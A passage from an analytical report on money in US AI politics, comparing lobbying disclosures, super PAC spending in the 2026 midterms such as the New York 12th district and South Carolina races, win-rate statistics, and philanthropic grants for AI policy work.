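| People | 2,136 | 2,210 | 3,570 |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 3,410 | 3,555 | 6,110 |
| Clients | 566 | 594 | 1,024 |

Counted consistently, AI lobbying grew over the two years by 62 percent in number of people and 72 percent in number of pairs. Comparing the two headlines gives growth of only about 5 percent because they use different measures.

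OpenSecrets found 774 clients that lobbied on AI in 2025, about 250 fewer than Public Citizen. Public Citizen's wider search explains only part of the gap. Nine out of ten lobbyists in its 2025 count were included because their reports mentioned AI itself, so removing the other search terms would probably still leave more than 900 clients. Public Citizen also merges subsidiaries with their parent companies, which should lower its count. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the search terms and in how each organization matches names.

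Bloomberg Government added up the income on lobbying firms' reports that mention any of several dozen terms, from "large language model" and "GPU" to "robotics" and "smart glasses". The total for 2025 was a record of almost $130 million, including $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. This method overcounts AI lobbying because it includes the whole fee on every report that mentions a keyword. The $60,000 from Microsoft to West Front, for example, would be counted in full. The method also leaves out the reports that companies file on their own lobbying.

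Estimates of Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying spending depend heavily on whether they count only payments to outside lobbyists or use the firm's own reports. Bloomberg Government found that the firm paid outside lobbyists $1 million in all of 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024. The firm's own report for the third quarter alone came to $1.3 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). That $1.3 million covered lobbying on cryptocurrency, taxes, financial technology and the annual defense bill as well as AI.

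A true upper bound would include in-house lobbying and be far higher than $130 million. OpenSecrets came close to one when it calculated that the organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on all their lobbying that year, according to Cheng and Tanglis. Bloomberg Government's figure for 2023 and 2024 together is only about $170 million. Both figures are based on filings under the same law, so the real amount spent on AI could be a small fraction of either total or a large part of the smaller one.

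The number of lobbyists is also an imperfect measure of lobbying on AI. In 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on reports that mention AI, the most of any organization. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51, and Nvidia had 28. Hospitals and retailers also had lobbyists on these reports, but this doesn't necessarily show that companies that only use AI are contributing to the fight over it, which would be evidence against Olson. A retailer's lobbyist may mention AI in a report on payment cards without the retailer contributing anything to the campaigns that AI developers care about.

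### What the companies reported

Company totals are more reliable because they come from the companies' own filings, but they cover every issue a company lobbies on. The figures below are in millions of dollars. A dash marks a quarter for which the published roundups have no figure.

| Company | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 | – |
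| Alphabet, with subsidiaries | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Google alone | 13.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | about 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | – | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

Most of the 2025 totals come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns to limit money in politics. The Amazon figure is from Bloomberg's list, which *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reproduces. The main sources for 2026 are Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, Munis' *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (all 2026). Microsoft's first-quarter figure is its second-quarter figure subtracted from the Financial Times'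 half-year total of about $5 million, which appears in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Issue One puts Microsoft's second-quarter spending at about $3 million, slightly more than the table does.

Alphabet has two published lobbying totals for 2025, $13.1 million in Bloomberg's list and $16.62 million in Issue One's. Both are correct, but they cover different companies. Axios' quarterly roundups, from *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025) to *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), list Google's spending as $3 million, $3.2 million, $3.6 million and $3.4 million. These add up to $13.2 million, which matches Bloomberg's total allowing for rounding, so Bloomberg's total covers only Google Client Services. Issue One includes Alphabet's other companies. Waymo, the self-driving car company, accounts for the largest known part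 of the $3.5 million difference, with four reports in Legilist's *Waymo LLC* that total $2.22 million. The remaining $1.3 million presumably belongs to other subsidiaries. Which total better measures AI lobbying depends on whether lobbying about driverless cars is included. Public Citizen and Bloomberg Government both count it as AI lobbying.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company. Over the first three quarters, Meta spent about $19 million, slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

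The growth was at the AI labs and Nvidia, though the available figure for them needs correcting. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One counted $4.4 million for the three companies. POGO most likely added the fees reported by outside firms to company totals that already included them.

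If POGO's growth rates are still about right, they can be applied to the companies' own reports to estimate third-quarter spending. A 23 percent rise from the second quarter gives $5.4 million, and a 61 percent rise from the third quarter of 2025 gives about $6.2 million. Either would be a record for the three companies combined. Fourth-quarter reports are not due until January 20, 2027.

These totals can help show who spends more on AI, even when we don't know how each company divides its lobbying money among issues. Nearly all of Anthropic's lobbying concerns AI in some way. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying, and Meta spent $13.1 million on lobbying across all issues. Meta therefore outspent Anthropic on AI only if AI made up more than 27 percent of Meta's lobbying. In 2025, the threshold was 12 percent.

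Headcounts suggest, but don't prove, that Meta could exceed either one. Issue One counted 89 Meta lobbyists in 2025, and Public Citizen found about 55 of them on reports that mention AI. If each lobbyist cost the same, the other 34 account for about $10 million, which lowers the upper bound on Meta's AI lobbying from $26.3 million to about $16 million. The lower bound is still close to zero, because the 55 also worked on children's online safety, privacy and many other issues.

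Even spending that was clearly on AI may have had little to do with the laws at issue here. Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. The company listed defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among the subjects in its report, according to Axios. In the second quarter it listed AI safety standards, but also funding for an Energy Department program and export controls, which the Commerce Department had just imposed on Anthropic. A sharp rise in a lab's lobbying may therefore be a response to its own trouble with the government and not to a rival's spending, which matters for the prediction that the two sides' budgets rise together.

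### Nonprofits, unions and copyright owners

The quarterly roundups by Axios, Issue One and POGO cover companies and their trade associations. They do not give totals for unions, Public Citizen or the main safety advocacy groups that lobby Congress, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Public Citizen's headcount comes closest to a common measure, but it groups all non-corporate clients together. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for 1,094 of the 6,110 lobbyist–client pairs in 2025, or 18 percent.

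The 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were all companies or business associations, and Tanglis and O'Grady list the last of them with 28 or 29 lobbyists. So no union or advocacy group could have had more than about 29, and Meta had roughly twice that many in 2025.

The more detailed breakdown for 2023 is of limited use because its "advocacy" category must include some business groups. Cheng and Tanglis count 79 pairs for 12 unions, about 2 percent of the total, and 425 for 63 "advocacy" clients. Advocacy, education, unions, research and government together make up 700 pairs, or 21 percent, but they attribute only 15 percent to non-corporate clients.

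Dollar totals for the nonprofits would need the same care as the companies'. Nearly all of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's lobbying is on AI, so its total would be close to its AI spending, as with Anthropic. Public Citizen also lobbies on drug prices, campaign finance and worker safety, and a union's report may cover dozens of bills, so their totals would be very loose upper bounds on their AI spending. Some of these organizations may also use the tax definitions of lobbying in their reports, which would make their totals look larger than a company's for the same work in Washington. A group whose staff spend less than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying does not have to file.

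Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The lobbying reports generally support his point about the imbalance, but "all" is an overstatement. Anthropic, which supports some binding rules, has outspent OpenAI in every quarter of 2026 for which both totals are available. But Anthropic also has its own business before the government, so its lobbying total is a poor proxy for money spent on safety rules.

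In these records, the best-funded opponents of AI developers are copyright owners, as the theory of concentrated interests predicts. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, counting only reports that mention AI, about as much as Nvidia did, according to Bloomberg Government. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which collects royalties for songwriters, paid outside lobbyists more than Apple, Anthropic or the chipmaker AMD did.

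## Election spending and the 2026 results

Lobbying reports name the client exactly but describe the subject only vaguely. Election filings show how much a super PAC spent for or against a candidate, often to the dollar, but not why. The advertisements seldom give the reason either. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, had collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs, most of which did not mention AI as an issue.

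### What the filings catch and what escapes

A super PAC files two kinds of reports with the FEC. Its periodic reports list donors, with the date and size of each gift and the giver's employer. Its expenditure reports list each purchase and the candidate it supports or opposes. A committee must disclose a large purchase within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks of a campaign, but it reports donors more slowly. The last donor report due before the November 2026 election covered gifts through October 14, so later gifts did not appear in a report until after the vote.

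Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favor data centers, used that gap, intentionally or not. It began running advertisements in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. In early December, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of Molly White's spending tracker, still listed no donations to the super PAC. The money most likely came from its parent committee, Leading the Future, because the tracker excludes transfers between affiliates from its fundraising totals.

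Other donors never appear in campaign finance reports. Both of the big AI networks include a 501(c)(4) group through which a donor can fund a super PAC without being named. A donor can also give through a newly formed company. If an investor sets up a company in March and the company gives $5 million in April, the report names the company, and reporters may need months to find the owner. Federal law prohibits giving in someone else's name, but an investigator has to prove that the company was only a front.

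Money for state races mostly stays out of the FEC's files too. It goes into state records, which vary a great deal in quality.

### Fairshake, the model from crypto

The AI networks copied a strategy that the cryptocurrency industry tried in 2024. Fairshake, a super PAC network with Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors, raised a very large sum from a few companies. It used some of the money to attack a few hostile candidates and the rest to support friendly ones in both parties. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a crypto-skeptical Democratic senator from Ohio, according to Fortune (2025). Crypto committees put $40.1 million into the Ohio race. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) shows from FEC records that these committees also spent about $10 million each to help two Democrats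 win Senate seats in Michigan and Arizona.

Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, called being anti-crypto "a good way to end your career". Boasts like these serve as a warning to other candidates, and White sees such warnings as a major purpose of the AI super PACs too.

Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, and a wider crypto bill made progress. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents both as results of the campaign spending. The timing fits, but the 2024 election also put a president and a Congress friendly to crypto in office, and the same laws might have followed without Fairshake. CNBC puts Fairshake's 2024 spending at $200 million, well above White's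 $133 million for all crypto super PACs. White counted spending on races, while CNBC's figure is probably what the network raised.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledged funding. It shares a strategist with Fairshake and, like Fairshake, uses separate super PACs to support Democrats (Think Big) and Republicans (American Mission). Its 501(c)(4) arm, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not disclose its donors.

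The super PACs raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. These four people supplied $75 million, or 93 percent of the total. SV Angel, the investor Ron Conway's firm, gave $500,000, and the AI search company Perplexity also donated. Olson would have expected roughly this pattern, in which a few donors give most of the money and almost none of the thousands of companies that merely use AI are among the donors.

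Leading the Future wants federal preemption of state AI laws, but its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that it does not oppose state laws as such, citing its support for the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, said in the same report that preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive rules. Both networks also support protections for children online. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether Congress should preempt state laws before it passes substantial rules of its own.

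Leading the Future received no donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI staff objected, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted donating. The article appeared in *Transformer*, a newsletter that is openly hostile to Leading the Future and whose reporting helped stir up the staff, but the donation figure comes from an FEC filing.

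The tycoons may have held back because the committee already had enough money. Its affiliates still held more than $20 million in mid-October and ended the election with about that much. But the contest model doesn't easily explain the unspent balance, since it implies that a well-funded rival should draw more spending from the industry. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, thinks the tycoons held back because their help might hurt the candidates who received it. In the model's terms, each of their dollars had lost much of its effect, and past a certain point more spending may have hurt those candidates.

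### Public First and the gift it could not use

Public First is organized the same way. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a committee also called Public First supports both. The 501(c)(4) group Public First Action backs all three. Its leaders, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, are former members of Congress, one from each party.

When Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, most reporters assumed the money was for campaigns. Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's announcement did not mention that the money could not be used to influence elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, this restriction came out only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government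 contractors from making political contributions. Neither the company nor the group had corrected the coverage before then. Transformer argues that the confusion helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future without having to spend as much. Anthropic first included the restriction in an announcement of its own in July, with the second gift.

Public First Action ran an advertisement telling viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him and urge him to stand firm on safeguards. Because the advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, it need not count as political activity under IRS rules.

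Donations restricted to non-election work can also let a group spend more of its unrestricted money on elections. Lawyers usually read the tax rules to mean that a 501(c)(4) group must keep election work below half of its spending. A group that spends $40 million in unrestricted donations could therefore put just under $20 million into elections. If a company gives it another $40 million for public education only, total spending rises to $80 million, and the group can put nearly all of the unrestricted $40 million into elections. Public First Action may have stayed well below this limit.

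Citation Needed's *Public First* calls Anthropic the network's chief funder, but the tracker's donor list does not show the company giving to the super PACs. The $3,154,900 listed under Anthropic's name is the total given by six of its employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May 2026. The same page lists $12.9 million raised and $23.3 million spent, which cannot both be complete. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* accounts for most of the gap, reporting that Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter.

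The largest known source of the network's campaign money is a nonprofit that does not name its donors. Carson told CNBC that its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. If the group kept to the conditions on Anthropic's two gifts, the public can rule those gifts out as a source of this money, but it can rule out hardly any other donor.

By the same standard, OpenAI did not give to Leading the Future, but its president, Greg Brockman, gave about four times as much as all six Anthropic employees together. The Tech Oversight Project has accused OpenAI of lying about its distance from the committee, given that the Brockmans supplied about a third of the committee's money. Hashim and Irwin add that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the committee. Anthropic has also formed an ordinary employee-funded PAC, AnthroPAC, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic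 Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### The other committees

Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic organizers founded in June 2026, wants strong AI rules and presents itself as the committee of tech workers, unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped for $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026), but Axios found nearly $400,000 in its account at the end of June. Most of the $5 million had presumably been pledged but not yet received. Seven current OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000, partly to counter their own president, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). By mid-October it had announced another $1.65 million in donations and spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.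 Tomorrow Together, another new safety committee, announced $4 million in spending in October.

Meta, by contrast, focused on state races. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in California, Illinois and Texas, and it set up another $10 million committee with Google for California's legislature. Jenkins cites an estimate by the Tech Oversight Project that more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had reached state races by August. State races are a sensible place to spend if state legislatures are writing rules a company dislikes, and they draw far less national attention than a Senate race.

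Leading the Future also entered state races, pledging $5 million to help Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race. Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to preemption, so either network could have counted a Donalds victory as its own.

### New York's 12th district

About a third of what AI committees spent on federal races in 2026 went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June primary in effect chose Jerrold Nadler's successor. In November 2025, the Leading the Future network picked one of the candidates, Alex Bores, as its first target. Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and the network objected mainly to the more demanding version he had pushed for. He was far from the front of the field, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg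 of bipartisan populist fury*.

By February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Those totals grew to $8.2 million from Think Big against him and $13.2 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC for him. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000. Jenkins puts the combined support from three AI committees at nearly $19 million, so the third must have spent about $5.5 million. It was probably You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused mainly on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.

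Published totals for the race differ mostly because writers counted different committees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million, which covers only the two big networks. Fortune's figures cover all the AI committees and add up to $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. White reports that crypto and AI committees spent $105.6 million on this primary and the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races combined. Subtracting the sums for Ohio and Nebraska leaves about $27.3 million, close to Fortune's total. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the only figure that does not fit, about $15 million for Public First's support, which may include some of the other committees' money.

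Bores lost narrowly to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who had been the favorite. Outside spending on the two sides was close to even. Bores's side had $19 million, and Lasher's had $8 million plus $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave to support him, according to Fortune (2026).

Lasher was not an ally of the industry either. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, and after winning the primary he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Whether or not the advertisements hurt Bores, they did little to change how the seat's representative is likely to vote on AI.

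Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety advocacy group, argued that the attack had backfired. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before it, and the reaction carried him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". He found it telling that Leading the Future did not celebrate. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a tech lobbying group, dismissed the safety side's account, saying "You only need to spin when you don't succeed" in a report that Encode AI reproduces. Bores said the race had shown that AI, which people had considered a minor political issue, was a leading one.

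Calvin's argument has some merit. An attack by AI billionaires gave Bores, an obscure candidate, a story, a national profile and a reason for rival donors to spend $19 million. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, concludes more broadly that the crypto playbook does not suit AI. But little-known candidates in crowded primaries often start in single digits and rise as voters begin to pay attention, and nobody knows where Bores would have finished if Leading the Future had ignored him. The attack may also have cost him votes among people who saw the advertisements while winning him others through the money and attention it attracted, and the election result does not separate these effects.

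The spending may have been meant to influence other legislators, but the evidence on that point is one anecdote. The same week, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and had campaigned against AI super PACs, won his race for the state Senate. Legislators who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill would not show up in election results.

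### South Carolina

After New York, the networks mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, while $50.7 million had gone to primaries. The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where American Mission and Building the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham, in her primary runoff and again in November. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

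The reported total for what Leading the Future's committees spent on Graham rose over time. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the election. Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and the tracker showed $5.2 million in early December. Late filings probably explain much of the difference. The $5.2 million is 14 percent of everything the committees spent on federal races.

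Unusually, the money was connected to an issue that voters could see. A committee formed to promote data centers was helping a candidate whose opponent had given the candidate a nickname based on data centers, and voters that day rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This resembles Culpepper's noisy politics, in which business loses its usual advantage. But Democrats also flipped Senate seats in North Carolina, Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and Maine that night (Friedman 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). Data centers cannot have been the main cause in all of those races, so Andrews might have won without the nickname.

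### Adding up the totals

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's election-day count. Earlier totals were lower mainly because they covered less of the campaign. CNBC reported $44 million for the two largest networks at the end of June, OpenSecrets' figure in the WYSU report was $43.3 million in mid-July, and the tracker showed $55.5 million in August.

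The groups listed here account for about $75 million of the $79 million. Leading the Future accounts for $37.6 million, Public First for $23.3 million, the third pro-Bores committee for about $5.5 million, and Tomorrow Together for about $4 million. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent at least $2 million, and Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back spent smaller sums. Smaller committees and purchases too recent for some of these counts could easily make up the remaining $4 million or so.

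Much larger numbers also circulate, and most of them come from the groups' own announcements.

| Network | Announced | Donations to super PACs in tracker | Spent on federal races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Up to $140 million | $80.8 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First | $100 million, including Anthropic's $40 million | $12.9 million, incomplete | $23.3 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | About $5 million at launch | – | About $1.5 million |
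| Meta's state committees | $65 million | In state records | – |

Public First's 501(c)(4) raised most of the group's money and can use it for education and lobbying, the only purposes Anthropic's gifts can fund. Leading the Future's network claimed $125 million by the end of 2025 and $140 million later. If it was counting pledges, Brockman's withdrawn $25 million would explain a good part of the gap between the money claimed and the money collected. Some of the rest may be held by Build American AI, whose fundraising is not public. Of the $80.8 million Leading the Future did collect, more than $20 million remained unspent, and a similar amount must have gone to staff, polling, state races and other things outside the federal expenditure reports.

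Spending also fell short of announced plans. In July, Public First Action promised $15 million to help a dozen Republicans, but its Republican super PAC had spent a total of $7.4 million by late October. However, the network's own expenditures would not include Public First Action's $3 million gift to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator and longtime advocate of AI safety laws.

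White's tally by party shows $50.2 million of AI money helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans, but the Democratic lead depends on one race. The tally counts an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats, so the Democratic total includes all $27.3 million spent for and against Bores. Without that race, more of the money helped Republicans, about $29 million compared with $23 million for Democrats.

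None of these totals includes what AI executives gave to politicians for general purposes. Public Citizen added up contributions from the technology executives who lunched with President Trump in September 2026, along with those from their families and companies. It counted money for his campaign, super PAC and inauguration, for legal settlements, and for projects such as the White House ballroom. The total was $227 million, Dayen reports, including $105 million from Elon Musk. The $227 million is nearly three times what all the AI committees spent on Congress, but nobody can say how much of it was about AI, since Musk had many reasons to want Trump elected. Still, the lunch ended in a voluntary safety agreement that Mark Zuckerberg had largely devised, so committees with AI in their mission statement may account for the smaller part of the industry's political money.

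### Why a win rate says so little

As of July, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries had won, as had 10 of Public First's 11. Public First's network had spent about two-thirds of its total on Bores, the one candidate who lost, so only about a third of its spending had gone toward winning candidates.

A Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a slightly different count and sorts the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losers.

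A win rate of around 91 percent does not show whether Fairshake's spending changed elections. If its money had no effect and it picked sides at random in the 18 competitive races, it would win about 9 of them and all 74 of the others, for an overall win rate of 90 percent. If its money raised its candidates' chances in the competitive races from 50 to 60 percent, it would win about 11 of the 18, and its overall rate would be 92 percent. Luck alone typically moves the number of wins in 18 even contests by about two in either direction, which is about as large as the difference between the two cases.

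Spending on a safe incumbent can reward past votes or help a donor gain access later, but the incumbent's win is not evidence that the money affected the election. White found that, across crypto and AI committees together, safe seats made up 61 percent of the contests and 18 percent of the money, while competitive seats made up 26 percent of the contests and 72 percent of the money. According to White, the two industries lost none of the races that were safe from the start, and most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

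The list below gives only the AI money spent in each competitive general election that had a winner by the next morning. The sums come from White's results and include what the committees spent on the same candidates in primaries.

| Race | Who spent | On what | Outcome for the spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million for Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million for Rogers (R) | Lost |
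| Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000 for Marques (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Mainly Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 for Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 against Evans (R) | Won |
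| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back | $977,000 for Rutinel (D) | Won |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout (R) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Ricketts (R) | Won |

About three-quarters of the money went to the losing side. Party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does, even though Leading the Future, on the industry side, lost both of its races and Public First, on the safety side, won two of three. Every Republican in the table lost except Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who faced an independent. The losers included Leading the Future's candidate in South Carolina and Public First's in Alabama. The committees that succeeded had mostly opposed a Republican in a year when Republicans did badly everywhere.

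Ohio is the closest case to a repeated trial. Crypto committees spent $40 million on the Senate race there in 2024, and Brown lost. In 2026 they spent $64 million to keep him from returning, and he won. Probably the national mood decided both races and the money changed the margins by an amount that cannot be determined from either result. A loss does not show that spending had no effect, because committees send their largest sums to candidates in trouble. Graham, for example, might have lost by more without help. Separating these effects would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements, so experiments on advertising are better evidence than win-loss records.

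### How the spenders read it

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. But Public First also backed Republicans who lost, as its rival did, so any setback was not specific to opponents of regulation. White adds that only one faction of the AI-funded committees would regard the Democratic gain in Colorado as a victory.

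Leading the Future had described its purpose in July as building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", a goal that backing safe incumbents can serve. Some of its choices are harder to explain, such as the $200,000 it spent on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Kovacevich doubted that voters cared enough about AI for either network to sway them on it, while Hashim and Irwin believed voters wanted regulation so strongly that no amount of spending could overcome it. Either view is consistent with the spending failing, but the difference matters to a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill.

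In early October, before the election results were in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated the remark as a confession. Days earlier, news had broken that OpenAI's president had withdrawn $25 million under pressure from the staff, so Altman had his own reasons to want the subject closed. But he also had little to gain by telling politicians that they need not fear the industry's money. Hashim and Irwin expected Leading the Future, which has more than $20 million left, to regroup for 2028 with a more partisan plan.

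## Philanthropic grants for AI policy work

Campaign money follows the two-year election cycle, but the people who write policy papers, draft bills and brief congressional staff need steady salaries. Outside industry, grants pay most of those salaries. Grant records usually show who received the money and how much, but seldom what it paid for, and they often appear after the relevant bill has passed or failed.

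### What the tax returns show

The fullest records come from private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. Each files Form 990-PF every year, listing the recipient, amount and purpose of its grants and naming its large donors. Public charities, which have a wider base of donors, file Form 990, which lists their grants above $5,000 to American organizations. The public version omits the names of their own donors. If a family foundation gives a think tank $1 million, the foundation's return shows the gift, but the think tank's public return doesn't name the foundation.

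Both forms can appear almost two years after a grant, as the returns of 501(c)(4) groups can.

Donors who want privacy can use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money goes in and later recommends grants from it. The host charity, which may run thousands of these accounts, lists the grants in its return but not whose account each came from. A person who gives directly, or through a limited liability company (LLC), files no public return. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, typically employs its American staff through an LLC that is not a tax-exempt charity, according to its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. Much of what the public knows about its grants comes from what it chooses to publish.

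Searching even a complete list of grants by name can mislead, because many small groups have no charitable status of their own and receive grants through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds the money for them. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that the AI Policy Institute's $1.6 million grant in 2025 went to The Hack Foundation on its behalf. A search of tax returns for the institute could miss this grant.

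A grant's stated purpose also seldom shows whether the money funds policy work. Private foundations can avoid the tax on lobbying by giving a charity "general support", so they usually list that as the purpose, whatever the recipient does with the money.

### The funders of safety advocacy

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

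Those are commitments, and many run for years. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The funder's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. These three grants total nearly $300 million, and none of them funds a campaign to change a law.

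Coefficient Giving has not published a total for its AI policy grants. It set up a U.S. AI policy team in 2026 and expected the team's new grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, sometimes much more. That would be a few percent of its AI commitments, or perhaps a tenth. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for policy, law, strategy and "technical AI governance". The last category is hard to classify because it covers engineering whose main use is to make rules enforceable.

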